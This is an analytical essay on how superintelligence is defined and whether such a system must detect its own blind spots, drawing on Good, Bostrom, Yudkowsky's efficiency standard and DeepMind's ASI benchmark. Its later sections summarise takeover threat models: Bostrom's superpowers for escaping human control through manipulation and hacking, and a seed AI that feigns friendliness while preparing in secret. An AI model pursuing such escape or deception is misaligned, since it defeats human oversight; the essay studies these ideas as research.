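# Must a superintelligence be able to reflect on its own reasoning? Definitions of superintelligence and the problem of blind spots

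## Definitions of superintelligence, and what is meant by reflecting on one's own reasoning

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds humans in all or nearly all kinds of thinking. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of it, mostly with machines in mind. They disagree about how much "nearly all" may leave out and which humans to use for comparison. These disagreements affect whether a system that is weak at reasoning about its own reasoning counts as superintelligent. Such a system might do excellent science but fail to notice where it tends to go wrong, follow a poor rule for making decisions, or never examine the goals it works towards.

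A system might outperform people by a wide margin at 17 of 20 kinds of thinking, including physics, engineering, medicine and negotiation, but do worse than a thoughtful person at the other three, which concern its own reasoning. Would such a system be superintelligent?

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, compared two imaginary systems on radar diagrams in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). Each of 20 points around a circle stands for one domain of thinking, and distance from the centre stands for performance. A grey circle marks the human level. The superintelligence lies outside the grey circle in all but three domains. The other system lies outside it in only two, and Sotos called it a savant, meaning a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are savants in this sense.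 Sotos did not say which three domains the superintelligence lacks, so treating self-examination as one of them goes beyond the diagram. Later in the essay, Sotos contradicted the diagram by writing that a superintelligence must by definition excel in "all domains of interest".

### The main wordings

The oldest of the standard definitions does not have this ambiguity. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read literally, this includes checking one's own proofs and questioning one's own aims, since clever people use their intellects to do both. But Good's argument from the definition used only a small part of it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. A system with three gaps could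 do the same if machine design is among its strengths and does not depend on what it lacks.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, loosened the wording to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". "Practically" allows exceptions, but Bostrom listed general wisdom among the fields, alongside scientific creativity and social skills, and someone who never doubts their own judgement is unlikely to be wise. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a magazine-style survey question, changed the phrase to "every significant cognitive domain". He again counted wisdom as part of intelligence and expected such a system to be extremely good at working out philosophical problems.

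Most later writers repeat the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Sotos quotes as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version no longer mentions wisdom or the best human brains. In a lecture critical of Bostrom, Wilks (2019) cited an even looser definition, that a superintelligence outperforms the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Bostrom conceded that this was vague. Wilks explained that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the problem to the concept of intelligence, arguing that the book hardly discusses what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it.

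Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, set a stricter bar in *Superintelligent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The entry grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) or optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or at least optimal across all cognitive domains. The definition includes "optimal" because a careful person can play games like tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine's failure to beat them is not a defect. The entry also ties superintelligence to efficiency, which means roughly that people can neither predict the direction of the system's errors nor improve on its plans.

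In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is guessing what one will observe before observing it, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. They define superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes every person at "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem". This adds a small exception to earlier definitions, for problems where people already do about as well as anyone could.

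The most concrete benchmark comes from *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. The paper uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one with superhuman abilities "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, does not count as ASI because it has only one superhuman skill. The paper sets no sharp threshold because it treats intelligence as a continuum, following the Legg–Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. Its benchmark is that an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of expert-level people who coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, a group about the size of a whole research field or a large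 corporation. The ASI should also need a tenth of the time or less.

The human side in this contest has only the technology and learning of 2010. People get better as their tools improve, and without this limit a group might build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so that nothing could ever outperform humans.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a different test, which they call human obsolescence. It compares the system working alone with the system working together with a large group of people. If the results are virtually identical, people no longer add anything, and the system is superintelligent. This test bears more directly on a gap in self-examination than any of the other definitions, because if people can see and correct a mistake that the system misses, the partnership should do better than the system alone. But the test would not detect a blind spot that people share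 with the system. Genewein and colleagues judge this bar higher than the contest with experts, potentially much higher, and keep the contest as their working definition. They worry that talk of obsolescence leads readers to overlook that people would still be needed to direct the system to results that people find worthwhile.

The system with 17 strengths and three gaps fares very differently under these wordings.

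| Wording | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No. "All" allows no exception. |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Doubtful, because general wisdom is on the list. |
| Bostrom, 2009 | Only if the three domains are not "significant". |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, if 17 of 20 is "virtually all". |
| Arbital | No, unless its poor results are the best possible. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Perhaps. "Almost every" leaves some room. |
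| Genewein and colleagues, contest with experts | Yes, on a generous reading of "virtually all", if it beats the experts at the other 17. |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | No, if people can supply what it lacks. |

### Which domains count

Whether 17 of 20 amounts to "virtually all" depends on how one divides thinking into domains, which none of these definitions specifies. Merging the three weak domains into one called "reasoning about oneself" would raise the same system's score to 17 of 18, or 94 per cent, while splitting them into six narrower ones would lower it to 17 of 23, or 74 per cent. Bostrom's qualifiers, "significant" and "of interest", shift the emphasis from the number of domains to their importance, but people judge importance differently. Few people care whether a reasoner can justify its own methods of proof, though someone about to let it rewrite its own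 code might care a great deal.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) specifies the list of tasks as a fixed battery of tests, grouped into families. For each family, it takes the difference between the system's average quality and that of a team of human experts, and divides it by the standard error of the difference. On the suggested setting, a result of 2 or more counts as a win, and the top level of the scale is for systems that surpass the experts in all the families. This definition is precise, but a weakness in an area without a test cannot count against the system. Unlike the better-known definitions, the scale also tracks how often the system revises itself without human help in ways that raise its results on fresh tests. This comes closer than the other definitions to requiring self-correction, but it measures only whether scores rise, so a system could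 pass by trial and error without understanding what had been wrong.

Dividing intelligence into prediction and steering avoids lists of topics, but it covers some kinds of self-examination more clearly than others. Foreseeing one's own mistakes is a prediction problem. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the book's companion website, classes choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, as steering. Asking whether one's goal is worth pursuing is harder to place, because the same page treats the goal as a free parameter that two equally able minds may set differently. On this definition, a mind that never questions its goal may therefore have no gap in its intelligence, while a reader who took Bostrom's "general wisdom" seriously would probably see a large one.

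### Whom the system must beat

The comparison group matters as much as the list of domains. Good compared the machine with any one person, however clever. In 1998 Bostrom compared it with the best human brains, and added that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book allows for collective superintelligence. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* was puzzled by the change, and suspected that a collective now had to outperform present-day collectives rather than an individual.

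*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model, makes the group comparison geometrical. It represents each type of worker as a point whose coordinates are competence in productive tasks and skill at coordination. A firm that employs only people can reach any average of those points, and these averages form a region called the convex hull. An AI is "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive domain, but "superintelligent" only if it dominates the whole region, coordination included. An AI could therefore outperform every specialist at the specialist's own job and still not be superintelligent because it coordinates badly. The model has no axis for self-examination, but a definition of this type that included one would exclude an AI that lacked this ability, however large its advantage on the other dimensions.

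The choice of comparison group makes an unusually large difference when the task is reasoning about one's own reasoning. The median person has no considered view on whether a decision rule is sound. A system with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject would beat the median person but lose to specialists, so the same machine could score 20 of 20 against the median person and 17 of 20 against specialists. Large groups also have an advantage over individuals, because scientists in a field criticise one another and can catch errors that the person who made them would never have found. A system that is bad at catching its own mistakes would therefore have difficulty outperforming tens of thousands of experts working over ten years.

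### Skill now, or the ability to learn it

Most of these wordings describe what a system can do at a given moment. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected that the standard definitions conflate competence with learning. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even though the child can do little yet, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. They would still consider the expert intelligent if a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories. Learning and competence are so intertwined in humans that the distinction rarely matters, but AI developers routinely separate them. A released system can be fixed software that performs tasks without learning anything, while the training process draws on the pooled experience of many copies and delivers the result as a download.

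This complicates the idea that a system might find and repair its own blind spot. A fixed program cannot make a lasting repair to itself, even if it recognises the problem during a task. The organisation that trains the next version might well make the repair, perhaps with the program's help. Whether the system can repair itself therefore depends on whether "the system" means the released program or the program together with the process that develops it. Drexler favoured looking at the whole process. In his view, general intelligence is an open-ended capacity to develop new abilities, and the thing that develops an ability need not modify itself.

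Some recent definitions put learning first. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes as a goal a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. It rejects checklists of skills because the range of possible skills is effectively unlimited, and recommends minimising the time a system needs to adapt. By that standard, a system that has 17 of 20 skills should be judged mainly by how long it would take to acquire the other three.

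Self-examination may be harder to learn than chemistry. A learner does better if it knows that it is failing, and a system that cannot tell where it errs may need someone else to point out what it needs to learn. It also needs feedback, and for a decision rule or a basic concept it is often unclear what a correct answer would look like. More generally, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which sorts definitions of AGI into families, points out that those based on learning rarely specify what counts as learning. It might include picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, or only further training, or full retraining. Until someone settles this, a system with very broad initial training can satisfy the definition by appearing to learn.

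### Theoretical reflectiveness

"Theoretical reflectiveness" is a convenient name for the ability that the three missing domains have in common. It is not an established term, and writers on logic, decision theory and AI treat its parts under separate headings. It means the ability to reason about the following six things, and to revise them where they turn out to be wrong:

- One's own errors. A doctor who knows that their diagnoses of rashes are often mistaken, and refers those patients to a colleague, has this ability with respect to rashes.
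- One's place in the world. The reasoner is a physical thing inside the world it reasons about, and others can observe, copy, damage or predict it.
- One's proofs. This includes whether the rules by which one proves things could ever lead to a false conclusion.
- One's decision rule, meaning the procedure that turns beliefs and goals into choices. A gambler may calculate every probability correctly and still follow a staking rule that ends in ruin.
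- One's goals, including whether they fit together and whether they are worth pursuing.
- One's basic concepts, such as "cause", "evidence" or "probability", and whether they still fit the cases to which one applies them.

People can have some of these six parts without the others, which is some reason to expect that machines can too. An excellent logician may be very bad at judging their own mistakes about other people, and a cautious businesswoman who knows exactly where her judgement is weak may never have wondered what a probability is. A system might have four of the six, or have all of them to a modest degree. It might also detect a fault but be unable to correct it, or correct its behaviour under outside pressure without having detected any fault.

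Theoretical reflectiveness differs from access to one's own inner workings. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an essay on future machine intelligence, observes that humans have almost no introspective access to the algorithms their brains run and cannot easily edit them, whereas machines can have both abilities. These abilities are an advantage, but people developed logic, probability theory and decision theory without them, by arguing about examples and writing down rules. Access also does not guarantee theoretical reflectiveness, since a program that can print its own code may be unable to identify the errors in it.

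Superintelligence is also distinct from consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Bostrom explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and the companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns readers not to take "artificial intelligence" to mean "artificial consciousness". Reflecting on one's own reasoning is distinct from consciousness too. A program that keeps a record of its failed forecasts, finds that it is overconfident about elections and lowers its confidence is reasoning about its own errors, whether or not it has subjective experiences. A newborn baby presumably has experiences but cannot reason about its errors in this way.

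### Whether the word applies, whether the system can exist, and whether it would prevail

Arguments about flawed superintelligences often confuse three questions: whether the word fits a system, whether anyone could build such a system, and whether it would defeat people in a conflict. For instance, the objection that a superintelligence would have noticed its own mistake is close to true by definition if we use Arbital's definition, at least for mistakes a person could notice. But it doesn't tell us whether engineers could build a machine with 17 great strengths and a mistake it never notices. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about definitions. If lightning sets the forest around you on fire, defining "fire" to cover only fires that people start does not make you safe.

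Whether such a machine can exist depends on how far its strengths require the abilities it lacks. Those strengths seem to depend heavily on the ability to notice one's own errors. An experimental scientist who cannot tell a good result from their own mistake will make little progress, so a machine with a general failure of that kind might never reach 17. Other parts of reflectiveness seem less necessary. Many excellent chemists have no theory of rational decision and could not say what a cause is. Genewein and colleagues allow that actual systems may have jagged abilities compared with people, even if general intelligence in the abstract lies on a smooth scale. Whether a machine could be formidable without a given part of reflectiveness therefore has to be settled separately for each part, and a definition that counts wisdom as intelligence does not settle any of these questions.

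Prevailing over people takes more than thinking ability. Sotos argued that an intelligence with no connection to the outside world threatens nobody, however brilliant it is, and that the danger lies in the weapons, laboratories and communications it can reach. A system that satisfies every definition of superintelligence could therefore lose if it had nothing to act with. Snakes have tiny brains, yet they bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them, so a system that fails every definition could still do enormous damage.

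A gap in the system's reasoning helps its opponents only if they know about it, can steer the conflict toward it, and have time to do so before the system or its developers fix it. The system's 17 strengths make each of these harder. Arbital's entry illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. A superintelligence cannot beat a careful player on the board, but if it badly wanted to win a real game, it might sabotage the player. Similarly, a system that reasons poorly about its own decisions could use its skill at persuasion or engineering to keep people from ever confronting it with the kind of decision it gets wrong.

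## The standard that no human can predict the system's errors

An opponent who wants to exploit a gap in a system's reasoning has to know in advance how the system will go wrong. Yudkowsky built a standard of cognitive superiority on this idea in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is efficient, relative to a person and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict. It has epistemic efficiency if the person cannot predict which way its estimates will err, and instrumental efficiency if its strategy achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the person can think of. Yudkowsky considers an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity, in every domain, almost surely superintelligent.

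The standard allows mistakes, even enormous ones, if no human could have predicted them. It applies to each domain separately, so a system can meet it for chemistry and fail it for questions about itself.

### Estimates

Yudkowsky's first example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but we shouldn't expect it to overestimate by 10 per cent, because it could follow any reasoning that led us to expect this and correct its estimate. Arbital's entry on superintelligence includes an imaginary critic who expects an underestimate because hydrogen atoms are light, but the system also knows this and could allow for it.

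The idea comes from the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices in heavily traded markets already reflect what traders know. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who claims to be able to repeatedly predict 10 per cent changes in the share prices of large American companies over a month is mistaken. Prices can be badly wrong and sometimes correct sharply, but nobody reliably predicts the corrections. If someone makes steady money by selling options with a simple strategy, we suspect that a large loss will one day wipe out the gains. Yudkowsky wants us to be at least as sceptical of a person who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates as an experienced believer in efficient markets would be of an uncle who boasts that he can predict General Motors's share price.

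The analogy with markets is weaker than it looks because outsiders correct a market's errors. They can earn money by finding a mispriced share and trading until the price is right, so the market doesn't need to examine itself. A single machine has to find its own errors unless its developers supply outsiders to look for them.

Epistemic efficiency also requires the agent to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the one any person or institution uses. If the true hypothesis were sometimes one that we can consider and the agent cannot, we would make better predictions than it does. A missing basic concept would cause this problem. For example, a system that could not represent the possibility of being copied would misjudge everything that depends on copying, and an observer who had the concept could predict the direction of its errors.

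### What a predictable bias costs

A system's error is the true value minus its estimate. Suppose its errors have an average, or bias, of b and a standard deviation of s. Each error is then b + r, where r is a random part that averages zero. Its square is b² + 2br + r². The middle term averages zero and the last averages s², so the expected squared error is b² + s². A person who knows b can add it to every estimate, which leaves only r and reduces the expected squared error by b², to s².

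With a bias of 10 and a spread of 20, the system's expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500, and correcting for the bias reduces it to 400. The square root, a measure of the typical error, falls only from about 22.4 to 20. A bias half as large as the spread is easy to overlook in any single estimate, and knowing about it mostly helps someone who can use that knowledge many times.

The person doesn't need to know the bias exactly. Adding a correction c gives an expected squared error of (b − c)² + s²:

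| Correction added | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 5 | 425 |
| 10 | 400 |
| 15 | 425 |
| 20 | 500 |
| 25 | 625 |

The definition concerns the direction of errors because someone who knows the direction can improve the estimate with a cautious correction. Any correction in the right direction helps if it is less than twice the bias.

The remaining 400 is the spread, and efficiency does not require the system to reduce it. Some of it may be impossible for anyone to reduce. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence's observation that uncertainty accumulates quickly the further ahead one looks, until the future becomes too misty to compute. An efficient forecaster of next year's weather might do little better than the historical average.

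A system can have an average error of zero without being efficient. Suppose it forecasts vote shares 10 points too low in every city and 10 points too high in every rural district. If there are as many cities as rural districts, the errors cancel in the overall average, but anyone who can tell the two apart can correct every forecast. A good overall record can hide a blind spot in the same way, because the blind spot concerns one kind of question.

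A system can be more accurate than a person and still make errors that the person can predict. Suppose a machine's estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 20, a person's are unbiased with a standard deviation of 50, their errors are unrelated, and there is no other evidence about the quantity. The machine's expected squared error is 400, against 2,500 for the person. But the best combination of the two gives the person's estimate a weight of about 14 per cent and has an expected squared error of about 345. So if the person's estimate is higher than the machine's, the machine's is more likely to be too low than too high, and the person can say so in advance. The machine becomes efficient relative to this person only by taking in whatever the person knows. For estimates, this is the same requirement as in Genewein and colleagues' test of whether people can still improve on the system's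 results by helping it.

### Plans

Yudkowsky gives a rule for judging claims about a hypothetical superintelligence's plans. Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence with goal U would follow policy π₀, but we can think of a policy π₁ that, as far as we can see, would achieve more of U (E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]). Then we should by default reject the claim. We still can't conclude that the system would follow π₁, because there may be an even better policy that we haven't thought of.

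The usual illustration is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is as many paperclips as possible. If a critic says that it would do X, and we can see that Y yields more paperclips, then either it won't do X, or Y has a flaw we missed, or X yields more than we thought. Yudkowsky usually advises simply replying that it wouldn't do X because Y makes more paperclips. He also suggests picturing the maximiser as a time machine that always outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips, so that we don't attribute human habits and oversights to it.

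The standard covers only mistakes as judged by the agent's own preferences. Someone who thinks an agent shouldn't want paperclips, for example, has not found a better plan for getting them. The standard also requires agreement on how to score a plan, which decision theorists dispute in some cases.

Tic-tac-toe programs can meet the standard perfectly, but chess is less clear. Yudkowsky wrote that chess programs were far ahead of every human player, yet people did not assume that every odd-looking move was brilliant, because a grandmaster with hours to think might have found a better one. For an ordinary player, though, the program is efficient, meaning that the player cannot predict its errors. If it makes an unexpected move, the player should conclude that it is about to do very well or that the move they expected was bad. The player can no longer usefully explain its moves by saying "It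 likes to move its pawn."

On Yudkowsky's account, a program can beat every human at chess without being efficient relative to every human. Winning depends on the quality of play over a whole game, but a single recognisable mistake is enough to fail the efficiency test. Go programs later provided a much clearer example, beating champions but losing to a simple plan.

### Why corporations fail the test

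Bostrom held that companies are not superintelligences because they are not intellects, while Yudkowsky's reason is that people can see their mistakes. Share prices often rise immediately after a company fires a chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had considered a mistake for years. The investors could not profit by correcting the mistake, so it persisted. The share price may well have been efficient, since it already reflected the bad policy, but the company was not.

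Markets can't easily be turned into planners either. Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market and get back a thorium nuclear plant design that no engineer could improve. If standard economics implied that corporations were efficient, we could get such a design by writing a good enough contract with one.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* separates the tasks that organisations do well from those they don't. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have found its strongest Go player, but it probably could not have played much better than that person. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team made up of the rest of the world. Boeing, however, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on the parts at the same time. Corporate strategy seems more like Go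 than airliner design, and companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

Companies can also find some of their errors cheaply with internal prediction markets, but few do. Employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, and the prices combine what they know. The entry suggests that managers may avoid these markets because the forecasts are often embarrassing. A company can therefore fail to correct an error that half its staff know about.

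### The argument that a superintelligence is efficient at every task

Is efficiency something extra, which a superintelligence might lack? A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry argued that it follows from superiority alone. The argument has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased. If it knew of a bias, it would correct it.
2. Predicting the errors that remain in one's own predictions is a task, and superintelligences are by definition better than humans at it.

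Suppose that a superintelligence makes an error that a human can predict. By the second premise, the superintelligence can predict it too, and by the first, it has already corrected it, which contradicts the supposition. A similar argument works for plans. If a person can find a better plan, so can a system that is better at finding plans, and it would presumably switch, since the new plan is better by the system's own preferences.

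This is the strongest argument that superiority brings theoretical reflectiveness. A system that keeps a record of its forecasts and their outcomes can look for patterns that would help it predict its own errors, using the same skills it applies to any other data, so it needs no special faculty of self-examination.

However, the argument rules out only errors that people can predict, so the system could still have blind spots that humans share. It also shows only that the system would correct its answers, not that it would understand why they were wrong. A forecaster who notices that their estimates are consistently 10 too low can add 10 to each. This removes the bias, but the forecaster still doesn't understand its cause and may be wrong again when conditions change.

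#### Is predicting one's own errors a domain like any other?

The second premise is true by definition if superintelligence means superiority at every cognitive task. If it means superiority at "virtually all" of them, predicting one's own errors might be an exception, and the conclusion no longer follows. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine with 17 strengths and three weaknesses if predicting its own errors is one of the weaknesses.

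The premise could instead mean that abilities go together, so that anything good enough at physics and strategy will also be good at foreseeing its own mistakes. That is plausible when feedback is plentiful. According to *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, while strong ones will fall well outside the human range. If that is right, gaps between a system's other abilities and its ability to foresee its own mistakes might be typical of the early stages.

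But unlike the weather, a system's own errors are what is left over after it has used everything it knows. A good learner has already removed every pattern it could find, so when it examines its remaining errors with the same methods and concepts, it will tend to see noise. A person with much weaker methods but one extra concept might see a pattern. So a system that is better than people at the original task may not be better at predicting what its method missed. To do that, it would have to go beyond its usual methods, which people also find difficult.

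#### What if the correction costs too much?

The first premise ignores the cost of computing a correction. Suppose each unit of squared error costs a system one cent. A bias of 10 adds 100 units of squared error, so removing it saves one dollar per estimate. If computing the correction costs three dollars for each estimate, a sensible system will leave the bias in place even though it knows about it.

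This objection is weaker than it seems. Once the system knows about a constant bias, it can correct it with almost no effort, so correction takes real effort only when the bias varies from case to case. Even then, if a person can work out the correction in five minutes, a superintelligence can presumably do it easily. The objection is stronger when the system makes millions of estimates and an opponent concentrates on one, because the system can't spend five minutes on each and has to recognise which one the opponent is studying.

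The first premise can also fail when thinking uses no time or resources. Corporations make mistakes that their own employees know about, because the knowledge doesn't reach the people who decide. Individuals can know that they always underestimate how long a job will take and still underestimate the next one. In an AI made of several parts, one part could detect a bias while another continued to act on it. A system that can't store what it learns, like the fixed programs Drexler described, might rediscover the same bias in every conversation. The claim that an AI can't be knowingly biased assumes a unified agent that acts on all it knows.

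#### What if the human has private information?

A factory owner who has secretly decided to close the factory can predict that a machine's forecast of next year's output will be too high. This isn't a fault in the machine, and Yudkowsky's comparison with share prices excludes such cases, because the person in the entry on superintelligence who can't foresee a 20 per cent rise in Microsoft's shares has no private information.

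It is harder to exclude predictions based on information the system lacks when that information concerns its own mistakes. Developers can keep logs of a million conversations, including the ones that went wrong, while the released system may remember none of them. They may then know far more about its errors than it does, even if it would be much better at analysing the logs. Giving it the logs would remove their information advantage. The system might then stop making the errors, or it might still make them. Only errors that persist with the logs would show a defect in its reasoning, but an opponent could exploit either kind.

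#### What if no feedback arrives?

The correction in the worked example depends on knowing that the bias is 10. Learning this from experience requires past estimates whose true values are now known. With n such estimates and independent errors, the average error estimates the bias with a variance of 400/n. Correcting by that average leaves an expected squared error of 400 + 400/n. This is 500 with four past cases, the same as without the correction, and 425 with 16.

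Without any cases, neither the machine nor the person can learn the bias this way. Questions about goals and decision rules usually have no such cases, which makes the standard much weaker for them. People may be unable to predict the system's errors on these questions simply because nobody can establish what an error is.

Reasoning can sometimes reveal an error before any feedback arrives. If a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain, we already know that something is wrong. A system could check its own answers for such contradictions, and so could its opponents.

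Feedback can also arrive for only some cases. A bank that lends only to people it expects to repay never finds out how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Its loan record could look excellent even if its refusals were badly biased. A competitor that lent to the refused customers would discover the bias and could make money from it.

The hardest case is a task that nobody has attempted before. *superintelligent ai will make mistakes*, a post from January 2025, argues that theoretical knowledge mostly comes from trying things and writing down what happened. A superintelligence that tries something radically new will therefore have no existing knowledge to draw on, and will sometimes fail. This affects self-calibration, meaning how well a system's confidence matches its record of being right, because a new task has no record. The post suggests that a system that knew it could take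 self-destructive actions might become averse to risk and refuse some requests. It would at least know the limits of its knowledge, even if it couldn't tell in which direction it would err.

One commenter replied that mistakes will almost completely disappear at extreme levels of intelligence. Such a system would fit simulations to its data. Because a simulation can contain millions of identical parts that share a few parameters, it needs much less evidence than an equally complex model whose parts all differ. The system could then work up from simulating atoms to simulating molecules, cells, people and finally the world. The commenter's one exception was that the system cannot simulate a smarter superintelligence without in effect building it. So even on this optimistic view, a system might not foresee the results of improving itself.

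The author and the commenter disagree about how often a superintelligence would err, but even frequent errors would not make it inefficient relative to us if we could not predict them. The author does not expect people to recognise its errors, and fears that it might kill everyone by accident while attempting some very advanced physics. Another commenter made a related point about Andrew Wiles, whose first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a mistake. Mistakes like that give chimpanzees no advantage over humans, because a chimpanzee can't predict an error in number theory, let alone exploit it.

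### Whether efficiency is necessary for anything

One commenter on Yudkowsky's entry, probably Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky elsewhere on Arbital, objected that hardly anything of interest depends on efficiency. The commenter argued that being efficient relative to people roughly means being smarter than they are in every way, which is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none. On this view, neither the safety problem nor the system's economic value changes in kind when a system goes from smarter in some ways to smarter in every way. The only thing that changes is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

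The commenter added that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, presumably because people can then rely on the system to understand what they mean. As a first step, the commenter was willing to assume only something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. It also seemed irrelevant to the commenter that corporations are not efficient, since people who compare them with AI are usually thinking about power and misaligned goals.

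Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs are understandable precedents. The concept is also a short answer to people who say that a brilliant AI would do something a human can see is foolish, and it separates superintelligences from weaker things such as corporations. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than a given conclusion needs, but insisted that an AI that is efficient in no domain is not relevant, since it could not even play superhuman chess.

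That last step is doubtful. Yudkowsky's own entry describes chess programs that were far better than any human but not efficient relative to the best programs, so superhuman play does not require full efficiency. It may require efficiency relative to ordinary players, which is probably what he meant, but that is a much weaker requirement.

Otherwise the two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Arbital's entry on superintelligence makes nearly the same concession, that most problems in AI alignment should first appear short of full superintelligence, which will usually be enough to cause a problem but rarely necessary. A system with a blind spot that people can see is not efficient, and by Arbital's definition it is almost certainly not a superintelligence, but we can infer very little from this about whether it is dangerous.

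How much a weakness matters depends on whether it affects everything a system does or only some situations. In a separate debate with Yudkowsky, about whether high intelligence is compatible with any goal, Christiano (2015) considered two projects racing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. "Efficiency" in that debate meant how much a system achieves with given resources, which is not its meaning here. If productivity varies at random by about a factor of two, a project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time, although the handicap matters more if the luck averages out or there are more competitors. This model suits a weakness spread evenly over everything the system does, whereas the harm from a blind spot depends on how often it comes up in the contest.

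## The standard that a few strategic skills are enough

According to *Relative ability*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki, chess programs could beat every human from 2006 but did not become efficient until about 2016. Some writers on AI apply the same idea to conflict in general, and think a system can prevail over people by being good enough at the few skills that decide conflicts.

Most superhuman skills don't give their holder power over people. Bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, as Bostrom remarked in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, but this gives them no such power. Bostrom also acknowledged that a program might answer intelligence-test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". So the standard needs a list of the skills that would give a system power.

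### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book names six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, summarises them:

| Superpower | What it would give the AI |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A way to make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Distant goals achieved, opposition overcome |
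| Social manipulation | Escape from human control, and support from people |
| Hacking | Stolen computers, money and infrastructure, and another means of escape |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space transport |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on the takeover |

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could outwit any single security expert would fail this test if the world's experts, working together, could keep it out. This demanding test is probably the right one, because most human power comes from groups. Grace (2022) pointed out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann among them.

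The AI need not start with all six. Bostrom thought that one strong skill could produce others, so an AI very good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. In the book's takeover scenario, researchers create a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself, eventually does most of that work, and perhaps acquires whichever superpowers were missing. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly, before it acts openly. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* agreed that amplification looks like the most important superpower but saw other ways to start. An AI with superhuman persuasion could get human researchers to improve it, and one brilliant at business or hacking could pay them.

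If this is right, a system with 17 strengths and three gaps may not keep the gaps for long. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, doubted that amplification could do so much. Bostrom's model says that the growth rate of a system's intelligence, I, equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O/R

Suppose that I starts at 1, that effort is I + 1, and that recalcitrance is always 10. Growth is exponential, and after 50 units of time I is about 296. Now suppose instead that recalcitrance is 5(I + 1), so that improvements get harder to find as the system gets smarter. Recalcitrance still starts at 10, but growth stays at 0.2 per unit of time, and after 50 units I is only 11. Both systems improve equally fast at first, so early progress doesn't reveal which model is right.

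Benthall argued that recalcitrance does rise, at least for prediction. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence, because the prior by definition doesn't come from data. And it cannot get better data just by thinking.

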